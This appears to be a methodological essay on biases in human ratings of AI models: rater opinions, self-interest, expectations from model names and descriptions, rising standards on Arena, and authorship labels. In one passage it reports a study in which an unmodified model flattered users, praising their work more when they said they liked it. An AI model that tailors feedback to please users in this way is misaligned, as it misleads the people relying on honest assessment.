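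The remedy is to record each rater's opinion and compare people on opposite sides. Suppose an answer argues for a ban on single-use plastics, and supporters of the ban give it an average of 5.6 while opponents give it 4.8. Both groups read the same text, so the gap of 0.8 must come from the raters. If three quarters of them support the ban, the answer averages 5.4. An equally good answer against the ban would get 5.6 from opponents and 4.8 from supporters, averaging 5.0, so the raters' politics alone would have produced a lead of 0.4. Giving both groups equal weight brings each answer to 5.2. Like census weighting, this adjustment suits only questions without a correct answer.

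Raters should state their opinions before they read anything, because an opinion recorded afterwards is partly shaped by the answer. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues ran, people who got support ended up about a point more convinced that they were in the right than people who got criticism. Röttger and colleagues recorded each writer's position on a 0 to 100 scale before showing any AI text. Asking immediately beforehand might make raters keener to defend their position, so a separate survey a few days earlier is probably safer.

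### Models built by the rater's employer

An engineer who rates her company's model may hold shares in the company, have friends on the team and know what the model's answers usually look like. At least some of this very likely affects her scores, but the size of the effect is unknown. The exhibition is the closest evidence, but it is only loosely comparable, because the creators in it judged their own work and had a direct chance of a prize, while most employees did not write the answer and gain only indirectly if it wins.

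Independent raters are still worth using because they remove the problem even when its size is unknown. They should receive the same pay whichever model wins and should not know who commissioned the work. A contractor that hopes for repeat business is only partly independent, so the developer should also set the rules for excluding raters before it sees any results.

When only staff can see a model, such as a confidential prototype, the company can estimate the bias on models it has already released by giving the same pairs to staff and outsiders. If staff choose the company's model 58% of the time and outsiders 52%, the difference in log-odds is about 0.24. That is an upper estimate of *s* if staff are otherwise like the outsiders, but staff may also know the subject better and notice real strengths that outsiders miss.

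### Outsiders who rate the same conversation

Personal advice, such as how to handle an argument with a sister, concerns one user's situation, so there is no opposing camp of raters to recruit. A team can ask outsiders to read the conversation and rate it on the same scale as the user. *Substance over Style* (2025) did this with 155 coaching conversations. Users rated their own sessions on 19 questions, and three experts rated the transcripts. Agreement between the users and the experts was low to moderate. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used the same design for a narrower question, whether the user and the model wrote in a similar style.

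Low agreement doesn't show that users are too generous. Two groups can disagree about which sessions were good and still give the same average, so a team has to compare the averages too. Suppose that users give their own sessions an average of 5.8 out of 7 and outsiders give the same sessions 5.1. The gap of 0.7 has at least three ingredients:

gap = attachment + the user's extra knowledge + difference in strictness

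The team wants to find attachment, which is self-preference, whereas the user's extra knowledge is a legitimate influence on scores. That knowledge can raise a score. A tenant who wanted a blunt letter to her landlord may be delighted with one that an outsider finds rude. It can also lower a score, as when the letter describes the wrong boiler and only the tenant can tell. The gap between users' and outsiders' scores is therefore not enough to work out the size of attachment. Suppose users score 0.7 higher and the two groups are equally strict. If knowledge adds 0.5 to users' scores, attachment adds only 0.2. If knowledge takes away 0.2, attachment adds 0.9.

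Two additions to the design help separate these causes. Before the session, users can write down what they want, and some outsiders can read that note. If those outsiders average 5.4 instead of 5.1, missing information accounts for 0.3 of the gap. Users can also rate strangers' sessions without a note. If they give 5.2 where outsiders without a note gave 5.1, they are more lenient by 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is attachment plus whatever the note failed to convey.

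If the gap between users' and outsiders' scores is the same for every model, it does not change their ranking. Suppose model A scores 5.8 with its users and 5.1 with outsiders, while model B scores 5.6 and 4.9. Both gaps are 0.7, and A leads by 0.2 in both groups. If B's users gave it 5.9 instead, its gap would be 1.0, and it would lead by 0.1 among users but trail by 0.2 among outsiders. The two groups' comparisons of A and B then differ by 0.3, which is the difference between the two gaps. An equal gap can still affect whether a model reaches a pass mark. If the mark is 5.5, model A passes with its users and fails with outsiders.

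Gaps could easily differ between models, because some flatter their users more. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same piece of work with and without the user saying "I really like" it. Excluding ties, the unmodified model's feedback was more positive with the statement in 94.7% of comparisons, against 65.2% for the accuracy-first version. Users who receive more praise might well give higher scores in return. But B's gap could also be larger because B is better at working out what people want without being told, in which case the users' ranking is the right one. The notes help here too, because if B's gap shrinks more than A's when outsiders know what the user wanted, some of B's advantage is real.

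Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found a strong halo effect when outsiders rated transcripts. The raters' overall impression coloured their separate scores for qualities such as trust and rapport. The paper recommends combining several raters per conversation, but if they all share the same overall impression, the combined trust score will still be a poor measure of trust.

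The comparison also needs many sessions. If the gap between a user's score and the outsiders' average has a standard deviation of 1.5 across sessions, a team needs about 200 sessions per model before a difference of 0.3 between two models' average gaps reaches two standard errors.

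## Controlling what raters expect of a model

A rater with no stake in a model can still expect it to be good or bad. Some expectations come from descriptions of the model in launch announcements, news stories or the instructions for the rating task. Others come from the AI the rater already uses, since an answer that impressed people in 2023 may look ordinary after a year with better models. The two sources need different precautions because a team can hide a description or give every rater the same one, but it can't make raters forget the models they have used.

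### An experiment with true and false descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much a model's description matters. They had 162 American crowdworkers each use one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5, or Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they were about to use, a third about a stronger model from the same company, and a third about a weaker one. They then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit sets of letters.

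Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a 7-point scale, the truthfully informed group at 5.33 and the undersold group at 4.79. The groups' average ratings for usefulness and ease of use, in the same order, were 4.21, 4.05 and 3.96 on a 5-point scale.

The undersold group's intelligence scores differ more from the truthful group's than the oversold group's do, but this is probably chance. Nobody had used a model yet, so only the page could affect the scores. Two thirds of the oversold group had read about a top model, two thirds of the undersold group had read about a bottom one, and the rest of both groups had read about a middle one. The truthful group was split evenly among the three, so its expected average is exactly halfway between the other two. The group averages also understate the full effect of the page. A gap of 0.67 between the oversold and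 undersold groups implies a gap of about 1.0 between people who read about a top model and people who read about a bottom one.

(One passage in the paper puts the first survey before the page about the model. That is probably a slip, because random groups that had read nothing would rarely differ this much.)

The gap narrowed after the three tasks. Undersold participants raised their ratings, oversold participants lowered theirs, and truthfully informed participants lowered theirs slightly. The larger the mismatch between the page and the model, the more ratings moved. The narrowing is well supported. Morabito and colleagues also conclude that the gap did not fully close, which is plausible, but neither the paper nor its appendix tests this directly. They report each group's average rating only before use, and their significance tests compare only those ratings. One chart shows how much each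 group changed, and another shows ratings before and after use with all three groups combined.

The groups also used different models, which complicates any comparison of their ratings after use. No page could oversell a top model or undersell a bottom one, so two thirds of the oversold group used a bottom model and two thirds of the undersold group used a top one. Some of the narrowing must therefore reflect what participants saw the models do. It would be striking if the oversold group did finish with higher ratings, because its models were weaker on average.

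The same imbalance affects a finding about how participants wrote to the model. On the letters task, oversold participants sent more messages than undersold participants, and their messages were shorter and built on the model's ideas less often. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but people may also try again more often when a weak model keeps failing.

### What changed participants' minds

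The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work. GPT-5 scored each submission from 1 to 5, and scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the strength of the model. They rose by 0.14 standard deviations with each step in the description, from undersold to truthful to oversold, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about ±0.24, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect.

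Morabito and colleagues then found that the quality of the work did not predict changes in participants' impressions. Its standardised coefficients, which would be 1 for a perfect match, were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Much stronger predictors were whether participants said the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and how much their confidence in working with it grew (0.47 and 0.36). The paper concludes that users were rating how the model had been presented to them rather than the model itself.

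This conclusion is too strong. Someone who expected excellent work and got it has no reason to change her rating, so quality could strongly affect ratings without predicting how they change. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's impression of it improved. Morabito and colleagues reply that participants answered the two questions at different times and on different scales, but this doesn't make the questions independent.

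The quality scores were noisy too. On a sample of submissions, GPT-5's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.30. Human raters agreed with one another no better, which suggests that the tasks were hard to judge. This noise weakens any measured link between quality and impressions, although the scores still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones.

The differences between groups were clearest in the letters task, which always came last. This could be because it was the most open-ended task or because the effects of a description build up over a session. Morabito and colleagues also did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. A simple correction for the six comparisons of ratings before use lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The gap in perceived intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups remains significant (p = 0.0009),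 but the gap in usefulness does not (p = 0.029).

### Expectations that last and expectations that fade

Other experiments also found that descriptions raise or lower expectations, but their results differ on whether the effect lasts once people use the model. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people rated suggestions of equal quality more favourably when they expected more. Language models acting as judges did the same, so replacing human raters with a model would not remove the problem.

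Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered people a choice between a model with a five-star performance rating and one with three stars. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. Almost nobody picked the three-star option until labels were added showing that it used less energy. Of the 173 people who saw those labels, 105 chose the five-star option and 68 the three-star one. Those who chose three stars reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The star ratings may well have caused these differences, but participants chose their own option, and people who give up performance to save energy may rate differently from others.

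Higher expectations do not always lead to reliably different ratings. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary mouse, and falsely told them in two of three rounds that AI was assisting their movements. The students' expected performance rose from 3.61 out of 7 without the supposed AI to 5.57 and 5.64 with it, but their ratings of workload and usability after each round did not reliably differ.

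The sample was too small to detect a weak effect. A mouse also gives immediate feedback, because a click either hits the target or misses it. Someone judging a letter of condolence has no such check and may rely more on her expectations. If so, descriptions should matter least for tasks such as running code and most for open-ended writing. Morabito and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the differences between their groups were clearest on the most open-ended task. But that task also came last, so the results can't confirm it.

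### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

When people already have an opinion of a model, its name can set their expectations just as a description would. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed its older models from ChatGPT. Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored the older model about a day later, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. These users knew which model they were using, so their judgement could have reflected the answers, GPT-5's reputation or annoyance at losing a familiar product.

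Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, ran the best-documented blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its 490 paid raters held 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice, with the models labelled only A and B. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases (about 408) and GPT-5 in 43% (about 366), and called the rest ties. Surge describes this as a clear preference, but if raters liked the models equally, GPT-4o would lead by at least this much by chance about one time in eight.

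In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 161 people with jobs such as teaching and counselling rated unlabelled replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. They also ranked the two models about equally overall, though they scored GPT-4o slightly higher on most qualities, including warmth and clarity. On the informal site that VentureBeat described, a slight majority of the users who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence because users chose whether to post.

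The blind results make it unlikely that GPT-4o gave much better answers across the board, but they don't show that the complaints were baseless. A paid rater new to both models lacks the attachment a regular user may have formed over months, and some of what regular users valued may only appear over many conversations. None of these comparisons included a matching group of raters who could see the models' names, so they can't show how much of the backlash was due to reputation.

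### Whether blind leaderboards have the same problem

Morabito and colleagues warn that the votes behind public leaderboards measure how well expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the models. For blind votes, this claim goes well beyond their evidence. Each of their participants rated a single model after reading its supposed name, whereas Arena visitors compare two answers and see the names only after voting. A visitor who has read that GPT-5 is brilliant therefore doesn't know which answer to credit to it. In the equation for one vote, the label term *l*(A) − *l*(B) is then zero, and any general enthusiasm or disappointment about AI affects both answers alike.

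The warning applies much better to star ratings inside a product, satisfaction surveys and any comparison that shows the models' names. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that it could also apply to visitors who recognise a model from its style.

Even when models' names are hidden, raters still have expectations of AI in general. Arena has let visitors reject both answers as well as choose between them, and whether they reject both depends on how good they think an AI's answer should be.

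### Raising the bar for unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured how this standard changed. They took Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases that the developer promises not to alter or models whose files anyone can download. They left out names such as "gemini-pro", which a company can attach to a newer model without telling anyone.

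When the same two unchanged models were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The models on the site were improving quickly over this time, and Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet visitors were no more satisfied, as the share of "both are bad" across all votes on the site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

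Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold for acceptable quality. A visitor rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it. Suppose she would score two answers 6 and 5 out of 10. With a threshold of 5.5, she votes for the first. If her threshold rises to 6.5, she rejects both, although she still thinks the first is better.

The votes from 2024 fit this account. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The votes from 2023 fit it less well, because the stronger model's share fell during the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and steadied only from December.

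Models' scores can change even when their ranking doesn't. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and a leaderboard counts every other vote as half a win for each side. If 64% of votes are decisive, its overall score is 61%, a lead of about 75 points on the chess-style scale. If rising standards reduce the decisive share to 50%, the score drops to 58% and the lead to about 58 points, although nobody's preference between the two models has changed. A leaderboard can avoid this by calculating its ratings from decisive votes alone.

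### Who became harder to please

A site's visitors change over time, so verdicts could become harsher because newcomers are harsher. Chen and colleagues checked this by following individual voters. Among the 24,508 they could observe for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. Newcomers also became harsher, with first recorded votes on a given pair growing more severe by 1.25 points for each month later that people arrived.

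The data identify voters by internet address, which several people can share and one person can change, so addresses only approximately match individual voters. But it is hard to see how this would also produce a steady rise in first votes.

Arena chooses models at random, and visitors who had just seen a strong one were no more likely to reject the next pair. Standards seem to rise instead through longer experience, both on and off the site.

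Harder prompts are the main rival explanation. If visitors gave the models harder prompts each month, the same models would fail more often, even under a constant standard. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length, the trend fell only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and it was 1.30 for easy English prompts. But the record contains no prompt text, so these adjustments rely on broad labels and may miss some of the change in prompts. It is also unclear from the votes whether people demanded more or just noticed more flaws.

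The data end in August 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, and it is unknown whether standards have kept rising at the same rate.

### How frozen reference models remove the drift

Chen and colleagues found a correction that works whatever the cause, as long as it affects all models alike. Of eighteen unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each, seventeen had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes in pairs that included them, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Anyone tracking these models separately would have concluded that almost all of them were getting worse.

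For each model, Chen and colleagues used pairs that did not include it to estimate how verdicts changed from month to month, then subtracted those changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. For example, if "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rise from 15% to 21% between March and July, and the share on comparable pairs of other unchanged models rises by 5 points, the model's adjusted rise is 1 point rather than 6. Across the eighteen models, the correction cut the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise afterward, and one showed a significant fall.

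It is important to leave the model out of its own correction. If its pairs helped to set the monthly changes, the correction would partly cancel out a real decline in the model.

An evaluation team can do the same on a smaller scale with a frozen reference model, an unchanged version that raters judge again in each period. Suppose raters find 80% of a product's answers acceptable in March and 78% in September, after an update. If the frozen reference fell from 70% to 64% over the same period, the raters' standard rose by about 6 points, and the product improved by about 4 points relative to the reference.

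That estimate combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. With 1,000 independent ratings for each percentage, the margin of error on the 4-point improvement is more than 5 points, so the team still couldn't tell whether the update helped. With 5,000 for each, the margin falls to about 2.4 points. Using several reference models is safer than using one, because a single model may suit one month's prompts better than another's.

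A team should run its reference models with the same settings each time, since a new instruction or length limit can change the answers even if the model is the same. Downloadable models are convenient because no company can withdraw them. Saved answers to saved prompts are an even stricter reference, as Chen and colleagues point out, because neither the task nor the text can change. A reference becomes less useful once raters reject nearly everything it writes, since its score then has little room to fall. The team should introduce a newer reference before that happens and have raters judge both for a while to link the two scales.

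### Setting up the evaluation

If the aim is to compare model quality, raters should know as little as possible about which model they are judging. The introduction should be identical for every model. It can say that raters will use an AI assistant and judge its answers, without giving a release date, a benchmark score or a word such as "advanced". The team should hide version numbers as well as company names, because the pages in Morabito and colleagues' experiment changed expectations even though they described models from a single company. Surge also swapped the labels A and B at random between conversations, which stops raters from forming an opinion of "Model A" over a long session.

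Raters can still have expectations about a model after a neutral introduction, so researchers should measure those expectations before raters see an answer. Von Felten and colleagues used a single question about expected performance, on a scale from 1 to 7. For a language model, the question could be "How good do you expect this assistant's answers to be?" If people who are about to rate model A average 5.8 and those about to rate model B average 5.1, either the set-up has revealed something about the models or the two groups differ. Asking the question may make raters more conscious of their expectations, so a cautious team would ask only a random half of them and check whether that half's later ratings differ from the rest.

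Morabito and colleagues suggest adjusting ratings for raters' measured expectations when a team can't hide a model's identity. This is better than ignoring expectations, but weaker than blinding. Cheerful raters may both expect more and give higher scores, and the team would then mistake their generosity for an effect of the model's description. To measure the description's own effect, the team can show the same model to two random groups with different descriptions. Any difference in ratings beyond chance must come from the description.

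Every rating needs a date, and an old score should not serve as the pass mark for a new model unless a reference connects the two periods. The same applies to training data, because an answer that raters labelled acceptable in 2023 might have failed in 2024, and a developer who combines labels from both years is mixing two standards. Chen and colleagues recommend asking raters which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. The comparison gives a ranking that is fairly safe from drift in raters' expectations, and the acceptability question shows whether people are satisfied.

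Removing the drift isn't always right. If people now need more from an assistant because they use it for harder work, their lower ratings accurately reflect how well it serves them. A company needs the adjusted figure to decide whether an update made its model worse, and the raw one to find out whether customers are happy this month. Chen and colleagues advise reporting both.

### When raters should see the name

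A named test is the right choice when a team wants to measure how people will receive a product. Customers will know that they have switched versions and will have read the announcement, so hiding the name would remove part of what the team wants to measure. Ideally, the raters are existing users who see the description that the company plans to publish.

Running a blind test alongside the labeled one helps show whether a problem lies in the answers or in how users react to the name. Suppose a new version wins 52% of blind comparisons with the old one but only 44% when a separate random group of the same users sees the names. The difference in log-odds, about 0.32, estimates the label term. The answers are roughly as good as before, so the company should look at the new version's reputation or at users' attachment to the old one before it retrains the model. If the new version lost both tests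 by the same margin, the answers would more likely be the problem.

The named test can also compare announcements. Morabito and colleagues advise companies against overselling because disappointed users may be less satisfied later, but their data offer little support for this. Participants rated whether the model had met their expectations on a scale from 1 to 3. The oversold group averaged 1.50, 2.30 and 2.06 on the three tasks, and the truthfully informed group averaged 1.56, 2.30 and 1.98. The oversold group was about as satisfied, even though it had weaker models on average. But participants had used the model for only one session, and disappointment may take longer to set in, so a company should ask the same users again after a few weeks.

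## Hiding whether a person or a machine wrote the answer

Raters who know nothing about a particular model may still have strong views about machines. Those views matter little when an evaluation compares two models, since they should affect both answers about equally. They matter more when it compares a model with people, as a hospital might do with discharge letters written by a model and by doctors. If the letters are labelled by source, the model's win rate partly measures what raters think of machines. The same problem affects scores when raters judge each labelled letter on its own.

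### Why the experiment needs three conditions

The best way to isolate the effect of a source label is to keep the texts identical and vary only the labels. Researchers randomly assign raters to see no labels, true labels, or swapped labels, which present the machine's text as human and the human's text as machine-written.

The reversed labels test whether raters are responding to the label itself. Suppose 55% of raters choose the model's letter without labels and 48% choose it with true labels. Raters may be marking the letter down because a machine wrote it, or the labels might make them read more closely and notice real weaknesses in the model's letters. If closer reading explains the drop, the model's share should also fall under reversed labels, because the weaknesses are still there. If raters are responding to the label, the share should rise above 55%, because the model's letter now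 appears to come from a doctor.

### A quarrel on a bus

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran this experiment with literary passages. The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one dull story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. They then asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney. Each person judged five pairs, all under the same condition.

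People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% of the time with reversed labels. The difference between true and reversed labels is 13.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The 13.7 points combine two effects, because reversing the labels takes the human label off one passage and puts it on the other. Adding true labels to a blind test would have produced a drop of only 7.5 points, but that was enough to turn a small but significant lead for the AI passages into a statistical tie.

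The labels also did more than distinguish a person from a machine, because they contrasted a famous author ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)") with a piece of software ("AI-generated, written by GPT-4"). Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar pattern, but only AI models evaluated the texts in that version, so it can't show how people would have responded.

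Queneau's fame probably doesn't fully explain the shift, which was 13.4 points among people who said they had no prior familiarity with the book. But someone who has never heard of Queneau can infer from a translator's credit that a publisher thought the passage worth printing.

### Plainer labels and a larger shift

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that people respond to plain labels. It used only "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". Crowdworkers made 16,200 judgements across three tasks, in which they compared human and AI summaries of news articles, human and AI persuasive paragraphs, and the readability of Wikipedia introductions and AI rephrasings of them.

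The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the AI text. The top row comes from Haverals and Martin's experiment and the others from the crowdworkers.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| News summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
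| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

(The paper also reports that true labels raised the score for human rephrasing by 32.9%. That is a relative increase. The share of judgements favouring the human text rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, or 16 points.)

Before stating a preference, workers in this study's unlabelled group had to guess which text a person had written, so the group was not quite blind. Guessing may have influenced their choices, but it doesn't affect the comparison between true and reversed labels.

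The shift was more than twice as large as in the literary experiment, and it is unclear why. A rephrased encyclopedia paragraph may differ so little from the original that people choose by the label. Crowdworkers earning 42 to 60 cents a task may also have used the label to save time. Haverals and Martin's participants seem to have done so to some extent too, since their median time per pair was about 66 seconds with labels and 78 without.

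In all four tasks, the unlabelled share is close to the midpoint of the two labelled ones. For literary passages, the midpoint is 54.7%, against 55.3% without labels. The gap is largest for news summaries, where the midpoint is 57.9%, against 55.0% without labels. The labels therefore seem to have had roughly equal effects in both directions.

### A bonus for people or a penalty for machines

Raters in these paired comparisons see both labels at once, so the results cannot show whether the human label helps or the AI label hurts. Absolute ratings can separate the two effects. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 Americans rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

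On a 5-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. The human label raised the average by almost a full point, and the AI label didn't lower it. People who saw no label may have assumed AI was involved anyway, in which case the unlabelled group isn't a neutral baseline.

The label made no detectable difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged about 3.84. But trust in the author made raters worse at telling good reasoning from bad, which is a problem for an evaluation. People who believed a machine wrote the comments rated the sound ones about 1.3 points above the fallacious ones, compared with only about half a point for people who believed a person wrote them.

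The effect was much smaller in health advice. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people without medical backgrounds read 12 answers to health questions, some written by health professionals and others by GPT-4o. An answer could be labeled as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. Answers labeled as human scored 3.80 out of 5 for trust, and those labeled as AI scored 3.67.

The texts themselves mattered more. Averaged over both labels, GPT-4o's answers scored 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62, a lead of 0.23. With true labels, though, the lead was only 0.11, so a team that ran just the labelled test would have missed about half of it. (The paper gives different p-values for these effects in its text and its table, but all are below 0.05.)

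Participants looked at the label more often when it named a human source and at the answer more often when it named an AI. This fits the idea that people read AI answers more critically, although eye movements can't show what someone was thinking.

### Where labels mattered little

One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e". Wright's translation obeys the rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. 39% of people chose GPT-4's version when the labels were correct, and 18% chose it when the labels were swapped so that it appeared to be the human translation. Each group had just over thirty people, so the difference could easily be chance. But there is no sign that people excused the mistakes when they thought a human had made them, which suggests that labels have less influence when people have a clear rule to check.

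Specialists also seem less troubled by AI in some settings. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning backgrounds to judge research-paper abstracts. Some were originals, some were AI edits of the originals, and some were written entirely by AI. The researchers told about half the readers which was which and asked the rest to guess.

Telling readers how the abstracts were written did not lower the ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in the fully AI-written abstracts averaged 0.54 among informed readers and 0.51 among those who had to guess. When informed readers saw all three versions side by side, they chose the AI-edited one 55% of the time. All of these readers had used language models, so they may regard AI editing as normal.

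Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosure itself builds trust. Readers who were told the authorship gave higher trust scores than readers who had to guess, both for human abstracts (0.78 against 0.38) and for AI-edited ones (0.83 against 0.28). This is weak evidence, because the reported tests show which averages differ from zero, not whether the two groups differ from each other. The study also did not include reversed labels. The readers who guessed were not really blind, since many of their comments were about signs of AI authorship rather than the abstract's merits.

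Labels can even favour the machine. The chemistry evaluators described earlier scored a model slightly above human experts only when they knew the sources.

A lower rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a text has less influence. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gallegos and others reporting that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. A team that wants to know whether a leaflet changes readers' opinions should measure those opinions before and after reading, regardless of how readers rate its quality.

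### Revealing the source after a first rating

Another design tracks changes in the same person's opinion. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as a thank-you letter, a news report and a poem, and to rate the author. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, chosen at random from 0 to 100, highlighted the sentences in question, and asked for the ratings again. In fact, GPT-4o had drafted all the texts.

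Across 990 evaluations, opinions of the author fell further as the share of the text announced as machine-written rose. The drop was largest for letters and other personal messages. On a 7-point scale, ratings of the author's trustworthiness fell a third of a point more for these messages than for factual writing, and likability fell about half a point more. But 38.6% of the responses were neutral or positive, most often when the announced share was below half.

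Asking readers the same questions before and after telling them how much of a letter AI wrote is efficient because each reader serves as their own comparison, so it doesn't matter that some are stricter than others. But it also makes the study's purpose obvious. Participants who are told that AI wrote 70% of a letter and are immediately asked the same questions again may conclude that they are supposed to change their answers. Telling some readers that AI wrote 0% is a partial check on this, and some of those readers thought better of the author.

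These ratings are also about the author, not the text. A reader can think less of someone for using AI to write a thank-you letter and still find the letter well written.

### The case for telling raters

People can respond to a label without being prejudiced. If you can't check whether a dose is right, it makes sense to ask who recommends it. Sun and colleagues point out that readers rely on the source when they cannot easily verify the content, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that labels may be informative in other settings, although theirs were not. Participants who saw reversed labels also had no reason to suspect the researchers of deceiving them.

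Knowing who wrote an answer can help a reader decide whether to believe it, but can also distort the rating she gives it. Suppose a patient would score an answer 7 out of 10 based on the text alone, and expects doctors' answers to deserve about 8 and AI answers about 5. If she gives equal weight to the text and her expectation, she will score the answer 7.5 when it is labeled as a doctor's and 6 when it is labeled as AI. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to follow the advice, but a poor way to measure the answer's quality, because the 1.5-point gap comes entirely from what she believed beforehand.

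Her expectations would also hide some of the model's progress. If its next version wrote an answer worth 8, her score would rise from 6 to 6.5, only half of the real improvement. Evaluations of new models are partly meant to test whether AI still deserves its reputation, but raters who rely on that reputation when they lack knowledge reproduce it in their scores. If raters can't check the facts, the team should give them reference material or recruit people who can.

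A second defence is that authorship can matter for its own sake. In the disclosure experiment, one reader said of a story or poem, "Even though the writing is skillful, it doesn't feel heartfelt". Others thought the author had been lazy, or that nobody should use AI for an apology. It would be odd to call these reactions mistakes, since a friend in hospital may care less about how a letter is phrased than that someone took the time to write it.

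A rater who marks a letter down as insincere because a machine wrote it is judging what the sender did, not how well the model writes, since the same words are equally clear and tactful whoever chose them. Asking raters "Which letter would you rather receive?" can make this more likely because it prompts them to consider the author, while "Which letter is clearer?" does not.

Blind raters can miss a false claim when its truth depends on who wrote it. A condolence letter that says "I lost my own father last year" may move them, but the sentence is false if a model made it up. A team can keep its quality ratings blind and have a separate checker, who knows the source, look for claims that only a person could honestly make.

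### Blind ratings, labelled ratings or both

A hospital that wants to know whether a model's discharge letters are as clear as doctors' letters should hide the source from raters. If it also plans to tell patients that a model wrote their letter, it needs to know how they will react, and raters should see the true label for that test.

When both questions matter, the hospital should run both tests on the same letters, with separate random groups of raters. A company can likewise test a new model version with and without its name. If the hospital runs only the blind test, it might send out letters that raters preferred without anticipating the complaints.

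An evaluation of answers for patients doesn't need reversed labels, since no patient will see a false one. Reversed labels help researchers study why people respond to labels, but they require deceiving participants, and researchers should explain the deception afterwards, as Nahar and colleagues did.

The labelled test should use the exact words that patients will see. In the fallacy experiment, flawed comments averaged 3.37 when labelled as a human's work with AI assistance and 2.59 when labelled as AI's work with human assistance. Participants took the first label to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, and the second to mean that a person had refined AI's ideas. A hospital whose doctors edit the model's drafts could truthfully describe its letters in several ways, and patients might react differently to each.

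A team running both tests needs about 700 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the 7.5-point one in the literary experiment. It needs more if each person judges several pairs, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

### Why each rater should see only one version of the test

Giving every rater some labelled pairs and some unlabelled ones saves money, but a rater who has judged five unlabelled pairs and then sees "AI-generated" on the sixth will probably realise that the study is about attitudes to AI. Some raters will then try to look fair by rating the machine's text generously, while others will give the answer they think the researchers want. When later pairs have no labels, raters may start guessing which text is the machine's, so their judgements of those pairs are no longer blind.

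Haverals and Martin kept all mention of AI out of the task and instructions for their unlabelled group. They also didn't ask this group a background question about using AI tools, because it might have made people think of AI.

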